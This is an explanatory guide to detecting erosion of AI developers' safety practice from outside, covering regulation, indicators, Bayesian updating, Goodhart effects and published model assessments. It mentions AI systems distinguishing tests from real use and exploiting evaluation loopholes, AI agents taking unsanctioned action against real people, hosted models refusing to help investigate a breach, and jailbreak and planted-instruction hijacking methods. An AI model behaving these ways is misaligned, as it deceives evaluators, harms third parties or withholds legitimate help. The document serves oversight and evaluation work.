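# How to detect declining AI safety practice where regulators collect little data

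## What a safety deficit is and why outsiders must infer it

Companies that develop advanced AI models work on making them safe as well as more capable. They test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse such requests, and decide when it is fit to release. Some governments require reports on this work, but others require almost none, and in most places the public sees little beyond what the companies choose to publish. Outsiders therefore have to use indirect signs, such as tests of released models, company documents and accounts from former employees, to infer whether a company's safety practice is getting better or worse.

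A *safeguard* is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it, such as a second program that checks each request and blocks the worst. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. For example, a user might disguise a request for a poison recipe as dialogue for a novel. *Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

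A *system card*, also called a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and safety tests. A *safety framework* is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management of this kind was still voluntary.

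An *open-weight model* has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Outsiders can test such a model without permission, but people with bad intentions can also take it apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and found it potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models NIST had evaluated. NIST also warned that anyone who hosts such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust.

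Several kinds of organisation watch developers from outside. National AI institutes test models for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in 2023 and publishes some of its findings, including in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is part of NIST and changed its name in 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Non-profit raters grade developers against one another, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index, and non-profit evaluators such as METR test the models. Academics devise many of the tests and attacks the others use. Concordia AI, in Beijing, reports on AI safety in China, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the most active unofficial connection between the Chinese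 and American safety communities.

### Deficit and erosion

A *safety deficit* is the gap between the safety work a developer's systems require and the work the developer does. *Erosion* is a decline in the developer's safety practice over time. Either can occur without the other, because a deficit is a level and erosion is a trend.

Suppose a developer's model is good enough at 50 hazardous tasks to need a test for each, and the developer tests 40 of them before release. The deficit is 10. A year later the model's capability has doubled, which in this toy case means 100 hazardous tasks, and the developer again tests 40. Nobody has cut a test or shortened a schedule, yet the deficit is now 60. With $N_t$ for the tests needed in year $t$ and $D_t$ for the tests done,

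$$\text{deficit}_t = N_t - D_t, \qquad \text{erosion if } D_{t+1} < D_t .$$

The deficit grew sixfold without any erosion. If the developer had instead dropped from 40 tests to 35 while the model's abilities stayed the same, there would have been erosion, but the deficit would have been only 15. A company that had tested five of 50 tasks every year since its founding would have a deficit of 45 and no erosion.

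An observer who looks only for decline will therefore miss a company that never did much safety work. Looking only at the gap may lead an observer to accuse a developer of cutting back on safety when its models have become too advanced for its existing tests. The first company needs to start doing the work, while the second needs to expand its work as its models advance.

Real safety work is harder to count than the tests in this example. There is no agreed way to measure how much of it a model needs, and the need may grow faster or slower than capability does. A count of tests also leaves out their quality. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so the same 40 tests may give less assurance than they did a year earlier. That loss of assurance could reasonably be called erosion too, but the narrower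 definition covers only a decline in the developer's own conduct, because the two have different causes.

### How a deficit grows without anyone noticing

Deficits can build up for years inside organisations full of competent, well-meaning people. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation in her study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In what she called the *normalisation of deviance*, a practice that violates a safety norm comes to seem normal because people repeat it without disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies her account to AI companies and draws four mechanisms from the literature that followed it.

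*Challenger* shows all four. O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, had come back damaged from earlier flights. Engineers documented the damage openly, but each safe landing counted as further evidence that it was tolerable. Barkett and colleagues call this *false assurance from prior success*, and the inference is bad even when the record is long. If a fault destroys one flight in fifty, there is still about an 80% chance that ten flights in a row will land safely.

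*Production pressure* had the same effect. The launch had already been delayed several times, and the burden of proof had gradually shifted from engineers showing that a flight was safe to anyone who wanted to wait showing that it was unsafe. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued on a conference call against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the seals would fail. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts on board.

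The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known that the contractor initially recommended against it. This is an example of *structural secrecy*, in which the division of labour and the chain of reporting keep safety information from the people who could act on it, without anyone setting out to hide it. NASA also had *weakened independent oversight*, because its safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch.

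Barkett and colleagues find the same four mechanisms in AI development. Good benchmark scores and releases without incident have the same effect as the uneventful flights. Companies compete to be first, and their safety teams work with different information from the executives who decide on release. Developers also write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks, and the expertise needed to check those frameworks is concentrated in the same few firms. AI is also a young technology with no mature standard against which to measure drift, so common industry practice becomes the standard.

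Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has weaknesses. They chose their historical cases from well-documented disasters, so the cases illustrate how drift works but not how often drifting organisations fail. Departures of safety researchers and rewritten safety policies fit the theory, but they could also occur at a company that is learning under difficult conditions. AI developers are also far more aware of such dangers than NASA was. Still, NASA's managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, so outsiders have reason to treat a developer's sincere assurance about its safety practice as weak evidence that the practice is sound.

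### What governments collect and what they publish

A regulator with access might catch drift that is hard to see from inside, and the public might learn of it from the regulator, but either step can fail. In a *permissive jurisdiction*, the law requires little safety work or reporting from AI developers. In an *opaque jurisdiction*, little information about developers' safety practice reaches the public, regardless of how much the state knows. Britain is permissive and fairly open, while the European Union requires a great deal from developers but passes on little of what they report to the public.

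*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for developers' staff, sets out the duties in Europe and California. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes the new Illinois statute. The table shows the legal position in late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | What authorities collect | What reaches the public | Main source |
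|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; evidence of compliance | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where the risk makes them necessary | Kodama and Chen |
| California (SB 53) | Critical incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Developers' safety frameworks; from 2027, yearly anonymised figures on incidents | Kodama and Chen |
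| New York (RAISE Act) | From January 2027, incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027, frameworks in more detail than California's | Kodama and Chen |
| Illinois (SB 315) | From 2027, duties similar to California's; from 2028, annual independent audits | Nothing yet | Morrison Foerster |
| US federal government | Access to models by voluntary agreement; classified cyber tests | Selected evaluations | Asia Society |
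| United Kingdom | Access to models by voluntary agreement | Selected evaluations and trend reports | UK AISI |
| China | Filings and security assessments, mostly about content and information security | Lists of registered services | Asia Society |

The European rules apply to models trained with at least $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. California's start at $10^{26}$ and place the heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Most large Western developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other means. Signatories must give the European AI Office an analysis of the root cause of each serious incident and engage independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model is at least as safe as a comparable earlier one. The European Commission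 has had the power to enforce these requirements since August 2026. However, the Code asks developers to publish summaries only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This makes the framework better evidence of practice than a voluntary promise, although the threat of a fine also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague. The law, as enacted, exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so state officials may know of a serious lapse that researchers cannot look up.

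Federal AI testing in the United States depends on developers agreeing to it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISSI's task as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISSI evaluate advanced models.

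An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a classified channel. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to build a secret benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (law firm McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The order encourages developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaims any power to license models (law firm Alston & Bird, *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*). The director of the National Security Agency decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

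The federal government may therefore know more about American models than it did a year ago, while the public has had trouble learning even how the tests work. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By early November the administration had declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In another voluntary accord, dated 29 September, the heads of several large companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI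 development*. The administration has not explained how it will check that they do so.

Officials also reportedly told the federal institute in June to pause publication of its evaluations. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the institute had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST lists new guidance from the institute, open for comment until February 2027, and an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model released in August, so the story went too far in saying that the institute had stopped publishing its research. But the model evaluations listed since the reported pause concern Chinese systems, so Americans can currently learn more from the federal government about the safety of recent Chinese models than about recent American ones.

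Britain's institute, UK AISI, also depends on voluntary access because no British statute requires developers to submit their models, but it publishes more readily. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the institute released an evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model within a week and warned that the model could hack into previously secure infrastructure. The institute has also disclosed an incident in its own cyber testing in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

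China's regulators collect a lot of data, but most of it concerns dangers other than catastrophic misuse. Generative AI services must clear a filing process run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, and developers of foundation models undergo security assessments. The agency publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) disagree somewhat about where this oversight is heading. Graylin found that regulators focused on information security and politically sensitive content, with little attention to catastrophic misuse, and that developers treated safety as a matter of compliance. Triolo saw a maturing network of evaluators, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable, but no public evidence that the laboratory could demand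 access to other developers' models before release.

A Chinese standards committee's safety framework of September 2025 covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse as well as loss of control. Z.ai also delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). However, an observer can learn very little from a successful filing with the Cyberspace Administration about how a model handles a request for help with a pathogen.

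### What silence can mean

If a developer publishes nothing about whether its new model could help make a biological weapon, outsiders can't tell whether its safety practice is poor or only its disclosure. The developer may have run no tests, or it may have tested carefully and kept the results private because it feared they would help people with bad intentions or because no law required it to publish them.

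Watching the same developer over time does not solve the problem, because disclosure also changes for reasons unrelated to safety practice. California's law took effect in January 2026, so a company's first published framework that year may reflect a new legal duty rather than new safety work. The American pause on publication could mislead in the other direction, since anyone counting public federal evaluations of American models would record a decline after June, just as the government was setting up a classified programme to test them. Outsiders know about Z.ai's two-week delay because Z.ai announced it, and a competitor that quietly took the same precaution would look more careless.

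Where publishing safety results is easy and customary, a company's silence is some evidence that its results are bad, because a company with good results has an obvious reason to show them to customers and officials. The evidence is weaker where secrecy rules or commercial caution would keep a careful developer silent too. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the silence is if safety practice has eroded than if it has not. A developer that used to publish its tests and stops, with no change in the law to explain it, gives more cause for concern than one that never published any. Comparing the developer with its competitors also helps, unless they have all stopped publishing because they have all stopped testing.

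## Choosing indicators and fixing a baseline

An *indicator* is something an outsider can observe that tends to change when a developer's safety practice changes. Anyone who looks through enough indicators will find one that has got worse. Suppose an observer watches 20 that move independently, each with a 5% chance of dropping by luck in a given year. There is a 64% chance that at least one will drop that year even if no developer has changed anything. The observer should therefore decide which indicators to watch, and how large a change would count as evidence of a change in practice, before reading any data.

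A written baseline also guards against the drift that Barkett and colleagues describe, in which each release without catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for. An outsider who relies on memory will lower their standards along with the industry.

### Writing the record

It's best to start from the practices that could erode, because starting from the data tends to define safety as whatever is easy to count. The five main ones are testing, safeguards, security, staffing and the authority to stop a release. Published lists help fill in the details. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on 37 indicators, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what twelve developers' policies share, beginning with the levels of ability at which a model would need new protections.

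For each safety practice, the observer identifies evidence that is visible from outside the company, records its current value, and writes down what change would count as a decline. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Practice | Trace outside the company | Value to record | Change that would count as decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | System cards, outside testers' reports | Dangers tested for; weeks that outside testers had | A danger disappears from the list, or testers' time falls by a third |
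| Safeguards | The released model's answers to harmful requests | Share refused, on a fixed private set | A fall of more than six points |
| Security | Stated protections against theft of the model; known breaches | Protections the developer says it has | The developer withdraws one |
| Staffing | Staff pages, job adverts, research papers | Safety researchers as a share of all researchers | A fall of a quarter within a year |
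| Authority to stop a release | Safety framework, company rules, past delays | Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them | That person or body loses the power |

A threshold should be larger than the indicator's ordinary fluctuation. If a model refuses about 90% of 200 harmful requests, the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone will often move the result by four or five points. The table therefore sets the threshold at six points, about twice the standard error.

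The baseline should record some values as "unknown" rather than zero. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Other values will look bad from the start. According to the Institute, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. These findings describe safety practice in mid-2026, and they are evidence of decline only if the arrangements were once stronger.

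The record should also state what would count as improvement. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. If the company finishes outside testing of its next model before staff start using it widely, the observer should record the improvement as readily as a decline. Every entry needs a date and the name of the model it describes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

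### Five questions to ask of every indicator

1. How much more likely is the observation if practice has eroded than if it has not?
2. How long after the decline does it appear?
3. Which developers does it cover?
4. What else could move it?
5. What would it cost a developer to fake?

An indicator that arrives late can't prompt anyone to act in time, though it can settle an argument about the past. For example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, based on each company's flagship model in May 2025. The scores came out in December, so they described models that were at least six months old.

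Coverage was also incomplete. Wan and colleagues approached 23 developers. Seven submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on six more. The other ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), got no score. A developer's absence proves little, since one company said its team was too busy. But a developer that is cutting back on safety has an obvious reason to refuse to take part, so data may be missing for the developers that observers most need to track.

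An indicator can move for reasons other than a change in safety practice. xAI's score in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from 1.17 in winter 2025 to 0.65 in summer 2026. Part of the fall may reflect missing information, because xAI failed for the first time to return the Institute's survey, which left the graders with less to go on. But part of it probably reflects xAI's conduct, because the graders also faulted the company for sexualised images that its Grok model had generated, including of minors, and no survey answer would have changed that.

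Some indicators are much easier to fake than others. A company can publish a pledge in an afternoon, but getting a released model to refuse harmful requests the company has never seen is much harder unless its safeguards are good. Brundage and colleagues similarly rank audits by how far the auditor has to take the company's word. Only at the highest of their four levels could an auditor rule out serious deception, and the top two are not yet feasible. Published documents are among the easier indicators to fake. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, but the documents could not show whether the companies followed them.

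### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

The first of these questions asks for the *likelihood ratio*. For any observation, it is

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{eroded})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{sound})}$$

Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the *base rate*, which is how common the observer thinks erosion is before taking the observation into account. The rule is simplest when written in odds. A base rate of 20% means one eroded developer for every four sound ones, or odds of 0.25. Then

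$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times LR, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}} .$$

Suppose a developer publishes its system card a month after the model. If developers whose safety practice has eroded publish late 40% of the time, and other developers do so 20% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 2. The probability of erosion then rises from 20% to 33% (odds of 0.25 to 0.5). That justifies a closer look, but erosion is still less likely than not.

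Dramatic news can be weaker evidence than this. If well-known safety researchers resign as often from companies with sound safety practice as from companies where it has eroded, a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence of decline, however much press it gets.

Nobody has counted how often sound and eroded AI developers publish late, so in practice these ratios are judgements, and an honest observer will write down a range. With a base rate of 20%, a likelihood ratio between 2 and 5 gives a probability of erosion between 33% and 56%. The base rate matters as much. Someone who starts at 5% and sees evidence with a ratio of 5 should end at only 21%. Two people can therefore agree entirely about a piece of evidence and still disagree about the developer, and it helps if both have written down where they started. (Multiplying in the ratios of several signals is legitimate only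 if the signals are independent.)

### How gaming changes the evidence

*Gaming* means changing what an indicator shows without changing the practice behind it. It affects the evidence unevenly, as a hypothetical example shows.

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 have let their safety practice erode. An outside body tests them all. Sound developers pass 90% of the time and eroded ones 30%, so 72 sound developers and 6 eroded ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the probability of erosion from 20% to 6 in 78, or about 8%. Eight sound developers and 14 eroded ones fail, so a fail raises the probability to 14 in 22, or about 64%.

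Suppose ten of the 20 eroded developers learn to pass as often as sound ones, perhaps by training their models to refuse the test questions. Nine of those ten now pass, along with three of the other ten. Eroded developers then make up 12 of the 84 that pass and 8 of the 16 that fail.

| | No gaming | Half of eroded developers game the test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of erosion after a pass | 8% | 14% |
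| Probability of erosion after a fail | 64% | 50% |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A fail multiplies the odds by | 7 | 4 |

When developers game an indicator, a pass loses more of its weight as evidence than a fail does. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, a pass loses 63% of its weight and a fail loses 29%. This is because developers have a reason to fake a pass and almost never a reason to fake a fail. Gaming therefore adds cheats to the passes, while the fails still come from developers that were unlucky or could not cheat.

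The test is still less useful to the observer than it was, because it now catches only 8 of the 20 eroded developers, down from 14. If eroded developers could all pass as often as sound ones, neither a pass nor a fail would help the observer tell them apart. So an observer should keep taking a fail seriously, treat a pass on a well-known test with caution, and keep some tests private. Private tests are hard to reconcile with writing everything down in advance, since developers can use a published record to prepare. An observer can get around this by depositing the full record with a trusted third party and publishing only the list of practices.

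### Goodhart's law

An indicator can fail even when nobody cheats. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, discussing monetary policy, remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when people start using them to control things (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *Goodhart's law* is now usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Keith Hoskin later reworded Goodhart's idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025).

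David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four could affect safety indicators. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure and the goal are only loosely related, so the top scorer is partly lucky. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a basketball team by height alone. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when someone pushes the measure beyond the range where it works. For example, a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test of harmful requests but would be useless. In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect, as when a company doubles its safety headcount by retitling its engineers "safety engineers". *Adversarial* Goodhart is deliberate gaming of the measure.

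How bad the damage gets depends on how far a score can depart from the truth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model,

$$M = G + \xi,$$

in which $M$ is the measured score, $G$ the real quality and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, high scores are less impressive than they look but remain good news. If very large discrepancies are common enough (formally, if $\xi$ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of $G$), the relationship reverses at the top, and among the highest scores a higher score goes with lower real quality. For an observer of AI companies, this means that an outstanding result on a measure that is easy to inflate deserves more checking than a middling one.

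Measurement sometimes improves behaviour. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the average score in an earlier round of the transparency index rose from 37 to 58. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute much of the rise to disclosures companies made during the scoring, when each released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The index had worked well as a measure of transparency, but anyone using it as a proxy for safety practice would have recorded a big improvement when companies had mainly disclosed more information.

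### Comparing a developer with its own past

The best comparison for a developer is usually its own earlier record. Its home country, business model and attitude to publicity affect every indicator, but they tend to change slowly, so they largely cancel out. But a single earlier reading isn't enough. The table gives companies' overall scores in three editions of the AI Safety Index, out of a maximum of 4.3.

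| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not scored | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 0.33 |

Measured against the winter scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), seven of eight companies had declined by the following summer, but measured against the institute's July 2025 scores, six of seven had improved. DeepSeek's score fell by more than half from the winter baseline but rose slightly from the July one. Only xAI ended clearly below both of its earlier scores, and only Meta clearly above both. With so few readings, it is sensible to count a change only when a company's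 new score falls outside the range of its earlier ones, and to adopt that rule before the next edition appears.

Safety test scores also need to be adjusted for capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, warns that some scores rise simply because models become more capable, and recommends measures that control for this. Suppose that models 10 points higher on a capability scale typically score 4 points higher on a safety test. If a developer's new model gains 20 points of capability, that alone should raise its safety score from 70 to 78. If the score rises only to 73, the model is five points below what the developer's earlier practice would suggest.

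A rising risk score may reflect growing capability rather than eroding safety practice. Concordia AI tracks models from 15 developers and scores capability and safety separately. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. A more capable model behind the same safeguards poses more risk, so the safety deficit can grow without any erosion.

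The adjustment can hide an industry-wide decline, because the expected score is based on the industry's recent record and falls if every developer is cutting corners. The observer should therefore keep the raw figures as well. Direct counts of work, such as the weeks spent on testing, need no adjustment for detecting erosion, but they do for judging whether the work is enough.

### Averages that fall when nobody gets worse

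Suppose a country has three AI developers and each scores 70 on some measure of safety practice. If a fourth opens and scores 30, the national average drops to 60, although practice has not worsened at any developer. Statisticians call this a *composition effect*. If the newcomer then went bankrupt, the average would return to 70 without any developer having improved.

Changes in which companies an index covers can exaggerate a decline. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, a trend Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. But four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition were not in the 2024 edition, and they averaged about 21. The five companies that left had averaged a little over 60. The nine companies in both editions fell by only about six points on average, and even that comparison is imperfect, because only nine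 of the 100 indicators stayed the same.

A six-point drop in the average transparency score can hide much larger changes at individual companies. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

Mistral's arrival had a similar, smaller effect on the AI Safety Index. The average across all companies fell from 1.56 in winter 2025 to 1.27 in summer 2026, but for the eight companies in both editions it fell only to 1.39. Following a fixed group of developers and reporting newcomers separately avoids this distortion. Newcomers still matter, because a careless one adds to a country's safety deficit.

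### When comparison across countries is fair

Comparisons between countries are fairest when the observer runs the same test on models that anyone can use. Concordia AI's results for the year to autumn 2025 did not divide neatly by country. Risk scores for three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, while scores for a fourth, Hunyuan, rose steeply in biology. Scores for the American GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, but the loss-of-control risk score for xAI's Grok rose sharply.

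Published documents are a much less even basis for comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, but cautioned that its criteria reward self-governance and information-sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already had regulations for advanced AI. Many Chinese technical standards are voluntary on paper, but regulators consult them when judging whether a company has obeyed binding rules, and violations can bring fines of up to 5% of turnover. A count of voluntary safety pledges would miss this regulatory pressure.

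The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the most severe risks from advanced AI, so a company could comply fully with Chinese regulation without testing for them. A fair indicator in any country is whether a company does a particular piece of safety work, whatever document or law prompted it. Language can also affect what evaluators find. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker make an extra search for the two Chinese companies they scored, but they still warn that information may have been harder to find and that some of their indicators may be designed around Western institutions.

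Changes in companies' scores are often comparable even when the scores themselves aren't. If an index scores Chinese companies too low by a constant amount, comparing each company with its own earlier score removes the bias. This doesn't work when the rules change in only one country. For example, California's disclosure law came into force between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index and gave large American developers, but not DeepSeek, a reason to publish more. For that period, xAI's fall is best compared with the record of other developers subject to the same law.

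## Testing the models a developer has released

An outsider can ask a released model for dangerous help and record whether it refuses, without relying on anything the developer has written about it. Open-weight models suit this best because a tester can run one privately, repeat each test as often as necessary and return to exactly the same model a year later. Many of the strongest Chinese models have open weights, so this testing is possible even where the regulator does not publish the results of official assessments.

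### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI, as the American institute was then called, finished assessing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in enough detail for another tester to follow.

The testers downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, where the company can add filters or change the model at any time. Developers often offer a compressed copy of a model, which stores each parameter less precisely and costs less to run. The testers chose the compressed copy because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own users, and they applied Z.ai's recommended settings.

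Small errors in set-up can make a model look worse than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the maths tests without a short formatting instruction that Z.ai supplies. The testers reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one on graduate-level science questions and one on competition maths, to rule out such errors. If the scores had not matched, an odd result on the safety tests might have come from the testers' own servers.

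The refusal test for cyberattacks used 30 private requests, each with an openly malicious purpose, because many cyber tasks also have legitimate uses. The testers gave each model the requests first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. They graded both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail its answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce nothing useful. A second private set covered sensitive biology questions.

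The testers also measured *hijacking*, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its user's emails or documents. In a simulated office, they tried 31 public attacks on each model, then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to that model.

For comparison, they tested American models with the filters their developers place around them for the public. They ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with nothing added, as anyone who downloads them could. This is a fair way to measure how easily a member of the public could misuse each model, but a less fair way to measure how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because the filters contribute to the American results.

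In these tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of the public attacks hijacked it, and it withstood more of the tailored attacks than other open-weight models did, though fewer than the American closed models. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American models. It never refused any of the ten tasks that required it to act as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working exploit.

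CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request has no openly malicious framing. Whether that is a fault depends partly on who is asking. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, reports that OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused to help it investigate, so it analysed its logs with GLM-5.2 instead. An observer should record refusals of malicious requests separately from refusals of exploit work, because an average of the two would hide a developer's decision to tighten one and relax the other.

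### Why separate assessments don't make a trend

In September 2025, CAISI published much worse results for DeepSeek. The company's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while American reference models answered 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Compared with the results for GLM-5.2, these figures seem to show that Chinese safety practice improved a lot in nine months.

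A third assessment, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), seems to show the opposite. It examined Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or from attacking a simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of ten attempts.

Neither conclusion follows, because the three assessments cover three developers and use different tests. The 94% for DeepSeek came from one common jailbreak, while the 2026 test used the strongest of 30 for each model. The Kimi K3 assessment included only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and it reported no refusal rate on a fixed set of requests. CAISI had measured the safeguards of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, alongside those of GLM-5.2, but that result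 can't show a trend without a matching figure for Kimi K3. CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's older Kimi K2 Thinking measured ability and political censorship but not safeguards.

An unchanged model can get different scores on the same benchmark. On ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the assessment dated 8 July and 24% in the one published on 23 July. The first score had a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second was equally precise, the gap is about twice its own standard error, which suggests that the set-up also differed slightly.

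Old models with open weights stay available, so a tester can take a test written today and run it within one week on DeepSeek's R1-0528, V3.1 and V4, using the same settings and grader. This produces a series for one developer on one scale, even though the test did not exist in 2025. The test should be private, because a newer model's training data may have included a public test, which would tend to raise its score relative to older models trained before the test existed.

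### Concordia AI's repeated monitoring

Concordia AI's monitoring of 15 developers comes closer to a time series. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and AI systems acting outside human control. For each risk, an index reflects both a model's capability score and its safety score.

The first report, on the year to autumn 2025, found that the highest risk index any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures are weak evidence that safety practice is declining, because the highest index reached so far can only rise or stay level. It would rise even if 14 developers improved and only one released a model with a higher risk index than any before it.

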